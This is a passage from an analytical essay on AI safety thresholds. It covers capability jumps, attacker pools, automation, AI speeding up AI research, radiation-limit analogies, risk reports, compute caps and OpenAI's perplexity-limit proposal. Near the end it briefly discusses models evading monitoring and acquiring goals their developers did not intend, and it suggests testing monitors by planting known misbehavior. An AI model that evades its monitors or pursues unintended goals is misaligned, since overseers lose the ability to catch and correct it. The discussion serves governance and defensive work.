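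Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the inner workings of ten copies each of five small models during training, the largest with 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The jump came at random points in training, but earlier on average in bigger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied that pattern into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability.

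So some jumps are artifacts of scoring and others are real, at least in small models on narrow tasks. Nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to see how much these jumps depend on luck. A developer usually trains one large model and tests it to find out which abilities it has. Scores on broad tests average over many abilities, so they tend to rise smoothly even if the model suddenly gains the one ability that an attacker lacks.

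### Why the reply doesn't settle the matter for harm

Partial credit is a sensible way to measure a model's progress, but a partly successful attack may do no harm. A biological weapon that fails at the last step infects nobody, even if every earlier step was done correctly. For such attacks, the all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize may be the one that tracks the danger. They allow for something like this, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

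Cyberattacks are different, because an intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may still be able to steal files or shut down machines. A smooth score is a better guide to danger there, though some kinds of damage require complete control.

Even where harm is all-or-nothing, the reply is useful because it separates sharpness from unpredictability, which people tend to confuse. A rise in harm can be sharp and still predictable. If success at each step is improving steadily, a forecaster can calculate roughly when the whole attack will start to work, but the estimate of per-step reliability has to be very precise. At 20 steps, 93% reliability per step gives a 23% chance of success and 97% gives 54%, so an error of two points either side of 95% makes a large difference. The method also fails if a missing ability arrives at random. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*,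 Wei still lists the difficulty of prediction first among the reasons emergence matters.

### The pool of capable people

A model can also increase danger by making an attack possible for more people. In the clock example, suppose a million people want to restore one. Each person has a skill between 0 and 100, and without help the job needs a skill of T. A model that gives everyone u points of help lowers the requirement to T − u, so the number of people who can do the job becomes N × P(skill > T − u), where N is the size of the population. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same formula to test scores to show how a smoothly moving distribution can produce a sharp change in the share above a fixed line.

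How steeply the number rises depends on how skill is distributed. The table gives three invented populations. In the first, people are evenly spread across the scale. In the second, skill follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In the third, 1,000 specialists have skills above 90 and everyone else is between 50 and 60.

| Skill needed | Evenly spread | Bell curve | Two clusters |
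|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100,000 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 200,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 300,000 | 23,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 400,000 | 159,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose each model generation provides 10 more points of help. In the evenly spread population, each generation adds about the same number of capable people. With the bell curve, the first 10 points multiply the number of capable people by about 40, while the last 10 only triple it. In the clustered population, the number stays flat for four generations, and then the fifth adds nearly everyone. No test of the model alone could show which of these populations matches the real one.

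*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a more detailed model of this kind for individuals and very small groups. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to make one then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk rises proportionally less than the number of people because Righetti assumes that newly capable people are less likely to try than established specialists. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% figure.

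In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a broader risk, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

These increases are large, but both studies compare only the risk before and after the capability exists, so they can't show how steeply it rises in between. If Righetti's extra 10% of graduates became capable over five model generations, with 2% added in each, the risk might rise by less than 0.2 percentage points per generation. The 2025 laboratory trial found no increase in the share of novices who completed all its core tasks, although its margin of error was just wide enough to include an increase of 10 percentage points.

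The simple model's weakest assumption is that everyone gets the same amount of help. Novices often can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong, so they may gain less than people with some training. The pool of people able to cause harm would then grow mostly by adding those who already had some skill, and a large cluster of unskilled people might never reach the level required. Researchers could test this by running trials with volunteers from many backgrounds and reporting success rates by previous skill instead of as one average. To estimate the danger, they would then have to multiply each rate by the number of people at that skill level and by the share who want to cause harm, which no trial can measure.

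### Taking the human out of the loop

Even a fixed number of attackers can do more damage if each can attack more often. A team with L hours of labor a year can carry out L/h attacks if each takes h hours of human work. If the team also has a computing budget of B and each attack costs c to run, the limit is the lower of L/h and B/c.

Say the team has 2,000 hours a year and each break-in takes 100, so it manages 20 a year. A model that does half the work raises this to 40, one that does 90% raises it to 200, and one that does 99% raises it to 2,000. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds 1,800 break-ins a year, while the first 50% adds only 20. If each break-in also requires $50 of computing and the team has $1 million to spend, its budget limits it to 20,000 break-ins. It reaches that limit when each break-in takes six minutes of human attention, and automating those six minutes would not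 increase the number further.

This is the best argument for OpenAI's use of "without human intervention" in its Critical cyber threshold. Astra's largely unguided attacks on a browser and an operating system suggest that human labor may soon stop being the limit. But the steep rise in danger comes before full autonomy. A model that needs five minutes of help per attack is about as dangerous as one that needs none, yet a rule based on whether a model needs any human help would treat them differently.

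The effect is much weaker if one task still needs a person. If the criminal team had to spend ten hours turning each break-in into money, it could profit from at most 200 a year. A biological attack still needs someone to do the physical work. Attackers may also run out of good targets, or reveal themselves by attacking too often. Evaluators could track this effect by recording the minutes of human help and the computing cost per successful attack for each new model.

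### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback, in which each new model speeds up research on the next, affects how quickly all the other changes arrive. Suppose a developer's first gain in capability takes 12 months, and each later gain of the same size needs 1.3 times as much research as the one before because researchers find the easy ideas first. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as it was with the previous model, the amount of work grows more quickly than the speed of research, and the tenth gain takes about 25 months. If each new model makes research 1.4 times as fast, the tenth gain takes about 6 months.

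The tipping point lies between these two cases, at 1.3, where the speed-up exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Nobody would notice crossing it, because the second gain would take about 13 months in the first case and 11 in the second, a difference well within the normal variation between releases. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress doesn't identify this tipping point.

The example assumes that every new model speeds up research by the same factor. In practice, the speed-up could shrink as computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Feedback would then produce a burst of progress that fades.

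Faster research leaves developers less time to react, though it doesn't hurt anyone by itself. If models advanced one row a year in the clock-restoration table, developers would have a year before scores rose from 12% to 36%. At one row a quarter, they would have three months. To detect feedback, a developer would need to record how long successive gains of equal size take, how much computing power each one uses, and how much slower comparable projects go when researchers work without the newest model.

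### Attack against defense

Defenders use the same models, which can make a sudden rise in danger smaller or temporary. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 unknown flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws every week. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they have 1,000 flaws to choose from at first but about 65 after six months.

The rise in danger is smaller if defenders get the model first. AISI estimates that open models take four to seven months to catch up. In this example, attackers who had to wait four months would find about 170 flaws left, and those who had to wait seven would find about 40. This is the argument for releasing a model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though it is weaker for equipment that people rarely update.

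Danger can also jump when new flaws start to appear faster than defenders can fix them. For example, if a hospital's staff can install 100 fixes a month, they can keep up with 90 new flaws a month. If that number rises by less than a quarter, to 110, the backlog grows by ten every month and reaches 120 after a year. Some defenders may already be falling behind in this way after the surge in disclosed flaws in June 2026.

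Defenders have less chance to catch up in biology than in cybersecurity, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to reach people than software updates do. A head start of a few months would therefore help defenders less in biology.

Researchers would need data about organizations rather than models. They would have to compare the time from the discovery of a flaw until most users have installed the fix with the time attackers take to get an equally good model. If installing the fix takes longer, a smooth improvement in models could bring a burst of successful attacks.

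### Small gains that multiply

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the risk from an attack as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success, and the damage per success. If a new model raised each factor by half, the risk would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), although no single factor had jumped.

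The paper's tentative results suggest this concern is realistic. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios the paper modeled, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. An evaluator who tracked only the chance of success, which is what most cyber tests measure, would miss the part of the increase that came from other factors.

A companion method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), could help show where the risk rises steeply. Experts estimate how each factor changes with evidence such as test scores, and a simulation combines their estimates into an overall risk. Researchers could ask for estimates at five or six scores and see whether the resulting curve bends. They should not tell the experts where any developer has set its cut-off, since people who know the cut-off may place the danger there. The result would still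 be expert opinion, but a sharp bend near a developer's cut-off would be better evidence for that cut-off than any of the developers has published for its biology tests.

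## What a fixed line does on a continuum, and what could replace it

If the danger from AI rises smoothly, with no such bend, the exact position of each threshold would be partly arbitrary, but that wouldn't mean developers should do without thresholds.

### A limit on a smooth curve

Radiation regulators have set fixed limits on a continuous risk for decades. They assume that the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is harmless. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries base their rules on, recommends that radiation workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average. In 1990 it put the risk to adults at roughly 4% per 1,000 millisieverts, so a year at the limit gives a worker about a 1 in 1,250 chance of a fatal cancer later. On these assumptions the risk doesn't jump at the limit, and a year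 at 21 millisieverts instead of 20 would cause about one extra death among 25,000 workers.

The ICRP reached that figure by comparing working lives spent at different yearly doses. It estimated that almost 9% of workers exposed to 50 millisieverts a year, the old limit, would eventually die from the exposure, compared with a little under 4% at 20. It judged the first risk unacceptable and the second just about tolerable. Similar reasoning could have led to a limit of 18 or 25, but not 500. For the general public, the ICRP recommends a limit of 1 millisievert a year from artificial sources. This limit is stricter because the public includes children and people aren't paid to take the risk, not because a millisievert does them twenty times as much harm.

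Employers must also keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can, so they can't treat it as an allowance to use up. Although some of the risk from radiation rises smoothly with dose, burns and radiation sickness begin only at doses of several hundred millisieverts or more in a short time, far above the yearly limit.

AI developers have less evidence to work from than the ICRP, which could base its curve relating radiation dose to harm on decades of health records, including those of atomic-bomb survivors. Nobody has a similar curve for biological uplift, so an AI developer has to guess how much harm its chosen threshold allows.

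### What a line is good for

A company that waits until it has a finished model before deciding what would be too dangerous will make the decision with a product ready to sell. Setting the line a year earlier at least means deciding under less pressure, but the company then faces pressure to change the line. Williams and Freund describe how this happened at Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. The company's early policies implied that it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it removed that language in February 2026. Even before then, a footnote had allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

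Anthropic's commitment to pause was weaker than it looked, but it still had some force. Williams and Freund doubt that the company would ever have paused, but they think the pledge made releasing a model without proper safeguards more damaging to its reputation. A law can deter such releases considerably more.

A line also gives engineers a deadline. Anthropic worked hard on its ASL-3 protections while its old policy required them, and had them running in May 2025. A deadline works less well for safeguards that nobody knows how to build. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says the strictest security level on RAND's scale isn't currently possible. A company that has promised that level by a certain threshold will have to stop, break the promise or decide that it hasn't reached the threshold.

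Rival companies can benefit from a shared line even when they disagree about where danger begins. If three companies would stop at slightly different points, agreeing on any one of those points is probably better for all three than having no agreement. But the line has to mean the same thing at each company, and an outsider has to be able to check it. "More than 10²⁶ operations" meets these conditions fairly well and "meaningful assistance" doesn't, which is a large part of why numerical thresholds are appealing even when they measure danger badly.

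### What goes wrong near a line

The ICRP has complained that people mistake its dose limit for a boundary between safe and dangerous. AI developers encourage the same mistake when they report only that a model "did not reach" a threshold, although models below OpenAI's Critical threshold were capable enough for the Hugging Face break-in. One remedy, suggested by the radiation rules, is a duty to keep reducing risk even when it is already below the line, wherever that is cheap. For instance, logging what agents do costs little compared with halting development, and a company can start before a model reaches a threshold.

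The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work for the company that would pay for the safeguards. Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

This can happen without any dishonesty. To show that a model has crossed a threshold for making novel weapons, an evaluator needs evidence about almost the whole process, and running the whole process as a test would be unethical. Missing evidence for a single step is enough to argue that the model hasn't crossed it. Evaluators applying that standard will lean towards "not crossed". Outside judges would help with the incentive, but they would face the same uneven burden of proof unless the developer also changed what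 counts as enough evidence.

A model just above one threshold also gets the same safeguards as a model just below the next, though the second may be several times as dangerous. In practice, developers have strengthened safeguards between thresholds, as Anthropic did when it extended its biology restrictions for Mythos 5 without declaring the upper threshold crossed. That was probably the right decision, but no rule required it, and another company in the same position could have done nothing and still complied with its framework.

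### The cost of putting a line in the wrong place

How much the exact position of the line matters depends on how danger rises with capability. In an invented example, developers may release models without special safeguards up to a line at x on a 100-point capability scale, and they build right up to it. A higher line increases expected harm, which is x²/100 in millions of dollars a year. A lower line makes safeguards obstruct more useful work, which costs (100 − x)²/100 in the same units. The total is lowest when x is 50.

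The last column of the table adds a jump of $40 million a year in expected harm once the line is above 52, because attackers can then do something new.

| Line | Expected harm | Cost of restriction | Loss from misplacing the line | Loss if there is a cliff at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| 45 | 20.25 | 30.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 30.25 | 20.25 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
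| 60 | 36 | 16 | 2 | 42 |

Without the cliff, an error of five points loses half a million dollars in either direction, and an error of ten loses four times as much. Small errors lose little because, at the best position, moving the line up slightly adds about as much harm as it saves in restrictions. In general, if H(x) is the harm, R(x) is the cost of restriction and both are smooth, a line misplaced by a small distance d loses about k × d², where k is half the curvature of H + R at its lowest point. Here k is 1/50, with losses measured in millions of dollars.

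With the cliff, setting the line five points too low still loses $500,000, but setting it five points too high loses $40.5 million. Almost all of the larger loss is the full height of the cliff, and a line at 53 would lose nearly as much.

The evaluator usually won't know where the cliff is. If the cliff is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, a line at 50 has an even chance of being past the cliff and loses $20 million on average. The best position is 40, which avoids the cliff and gives up only $2 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the cliff exists, the best position is 45, so the evaluator should still leave a margin, but a smaller one.

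A developer can therefore justify acting early if there is a reasonable chance that danger jumps somewhere near a threshold, even without proof that it jumps at the threshold itself. Chains of attack steps or a large group of nearly capable people could each produce such a jump. If danger rises smoothly, it matters very little whether the cut-off is the 78th or the 80th percentile of expert scores. If there may be a jump nearby, the developer should choose a cut-off well below both.

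A smooth curve can be steep enough to treat as a cliff. In the clock example, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95% tripled the chance of finishing. An evaluator who can measure reliability only to within five points should treat that rise as a cliff, because they could easily place the line on the wrong side of it.

Margins have drawbacks too. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries in Fable 5, it also blocked queries from students and vaccine researchers. If evaluators add a generous margin to every test and the company adds another to the final verdict, the combined margin may be far larger than anyone intended.

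### More levels, closer together

If safeguards should get stronger as danger grows, more levels would fit them to the danger more closely, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. Doubling the number of evenly spaced levels halves the largest gap between a model and the level designed for it, so by the same square law the average loss falls to a quarter. Going from one level to two removes 75% of the original loss, from two to four another 19%, and from four to eight less than 5%.

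Noise in the tests also limits how closely thresholds can be spaced. Scores on the virology troubleshooting test have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so if thresholds were two points apart, models would move above or below them by chance.

Google DeepMind added a lower tier to its framework in April 2026, whereas Anthropic had dropped its ladder of safety levels that February. Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. It now specifies them only for the next capability level, because it considers planning further ahead "overly rigid", according to Williams and Freund.

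Intermediate levels would be most useful if developers tied them to results they can collect. In its trial with trained biologists, for example, Anthropic named only one notable result in advance, an average below 1.8 critical mistakes. It could also have set milder duties at higher averages, such as more monitoring at four and restricted access at three. With such small groups, the average could still cross a line by chance, but a false alarm would do fairly little harm because the duties would be mild. If the company announced these levels in advance and a result then reached one, the burden would also be on the company to justify not tightening its safeguards.

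### Limits on the risk itself

A developer could set a limit on risk instead of capability, usually measuring risk as expected harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such a limit more principled than a capability threshold, because it concerns the harm people want to avoid, but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies define tolerable risk first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable.

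A risk limit would cover factors that a capability threshold leaves out. For example, the gap in Anthropic's biology filters raised the risk without any change in the model, and faster vaccine production would lower it.

A limit on estimated risk is hard to apply when the estimate is so uncertain. Righetti estimated a 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic once AI is helping attackers, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. If a regulator set the limit at 2%, the central estimate would be below it, but much of the range would be above it. Someone would have to choose which estimate to use, and a company that wanted to release its model would prefer the central one. Quantitative risk models published since 2024 make the assumptions easier to inspect, but they still rely on experts for many of the numbers.

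Multiplying probability by severity also treats very different dangers as equal. A 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in a million chance of 10 million deaths both come to ten expected deaths. A society might reasonably insist on a stricter limit for the second, because it would struggle more to recover from 10 million deaths. It could set a separate maximum probability for each size of disaster, though each maximum would be another line on a continuum.

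For now, Koessler and colleagues seem right about the separate roles of risk limits and capability thresholds. If developers stated a risk limit, outsiders could examine and dispute the reason for a capability threshold. Current frameworks rarely give such a reason.

### Judging a model against its rivals

Google DeepMind's criteria for accepting a risk let it consider rivals' models, and Anthropic may now base a decision partly on marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. The baseline for these comparisons moves as rivals release new models, which has both strengths and weaknesses.

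Risk can climb especially fast when companies measure themselves against each other. Suppose two companies each refuse to release a model more than 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, five from each, the newest model could be 2.6 times as risky as the one they started from, without either company breaking the rule. The rule also gives each company an incentive to find that its model adds little risk. Williams and Freund think Anthropic would have had this incentive if it had kept its pause commitment and used the exception for rivals to avoid pausing.

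If Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must now approve the report explaining that decision. Anthropic's reports must also assess overall risk, so readers can at least see the total rising. A developer could go further by setting a level of total risk above which it would no longer accept the comparison with rivals as a reason to proceed.

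### Risk Reports

Anthropic mainly replaced its old safety levels with those reports. It committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. In each report, Anthropic describes the threats, test results and safeguards, then argues for a conclusion about how much risk remains. It also recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become much more likely once models reach certain thresholds, but it doesn't promise to do so alone.

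An argument can include evidence that a score leaves out, and it doesn't require treating a model at 79% as different in kind from one at 80%. Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They would rather a company be honest about what it will do than keep a promise in its policy that it won't follow. They also value the information about internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to them.

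Williams and Freund still have serious doubts. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only when a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the report is significantly redacted, both at once. A report could also conclude that the risk is unacceptably high and then justify releasing the model anyway. They expect that to cause much less of a stir than a pause would have, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

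The August 2026 report supports both sides. It gave outsiders reasoning they could challenge, and METR, which had access to a fuller version, disagreed with part of it. But the argument was largely about whether progress had sped up "by a factor of 2", so the report made the judgment about the line easier to examine without replacing the line. That may be the most that such reports can do, since somebody still has to decide when an argument is too weak for the company to proceed.

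### What a compute number can stand for

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, which does not measure danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ to define frontier models. This tenfold difference does not reflect a difference in danger between Europe and the two states. Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest that it is worth roughly eight months of progress by the leading models.

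A compute threshold can work as a filter that picks out models for a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), defends thresholds on this basis, calling them imperfect but among the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models. In comments to a Californian working group, LawAI (2025) recommended using compute as an initial filter and adding capability tests. It also listed four qualities to look for in a legal definition: how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to get around, how clear it is and how easily it can change.

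Compute is a clear measure, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. It tracks risk less well, because methods improve and a smaller model trained next year may match a larger one trained today. The laws partly allow for this. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute line, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't belong there. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

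These duties are mostly to test, report and publish, so a filter set somewhat too low causes some unnecessary paperwork. A filter set too high is worse, but regulators can correct the mistake if they have another way to catch the models the filter misses.

Some campaigners want to use a compute number as a cap that no developer may exceed. In one version, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. The cap would then have to represent the largest acceptable model, so improvements in methods matter a great deal. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9× a year. Under a fixed cap, it would still grow 3× a year through better methods, which is half the usual pace on a logarithmic scale. To keep effective compute constant, regulators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year.

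The real effect could be larger, because a cap on all of a developer's computing power would also slow its experiments. A cap on single training runs might instead speed up experiments by freeing chips for them.

If danger increases gradually, a compute cap can't mark the last safe model. It can give defenders time, and the right cap depends on how much time they need and what they would do with it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a more direct way to gain time. The first of its four options is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power for running models rather than training them. The ban would need a start date and a decision about when to lift it, but no capability threshold.

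### A limit measured by perplexity

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if it ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Doing so would require some measure of AI's progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested one that November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took it up in *People must remain in control of the future*.

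Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

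*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the right token rises from 49.7% to 50.7% across that range. Pachocki is extrapolating from recent progress, says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and doesn't claim that danger begins at 0.70.

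Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

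Even measuring the same thing at two companies takes some care. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.57, and the second looks much more advanced. Measuring loss per character fixes this, and OpenAI's staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard.

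A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later training and reasoning models, and nearly all of it could have happened without crossing a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4.

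Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gain took about eleven months, which is faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models, if the scores are on the same scale as Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3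 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate cheating would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

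Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals their developers don't want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models more dangerous at the same perplexity, which is worse than leaving some of the danger unmeasured.

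Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and estimated how their scores on Epoch AI's index depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown may be smaller, because companies would have a strong incentive to put more work into methods the cap doesn't restrict. But halving the pace would still give defenders twice as long to prepare for each gain.

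Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would catch much of what perplexity misses, but each measure would need its own limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any capability limit because companies could keep improving their methods while they waited, then advance all at once when the limit was lifted or someone stole the results. He prefers caps on compute.

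The most promising part of OpenAI's proposal may be its reason for stopping. Pachocki wants companies to wait at the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning. That would place the line where current safeguards are running out, so nobody would have to show that danger jumps there. Developers could test whether safeguards are running out by hiding known misbehavior in a model's work and recording how much of it their monitors catch as models improve. If the share caught fell from 99% to 95% and then to 80%, they would still have to decide how low was too low, but they could base that decision on measurements.
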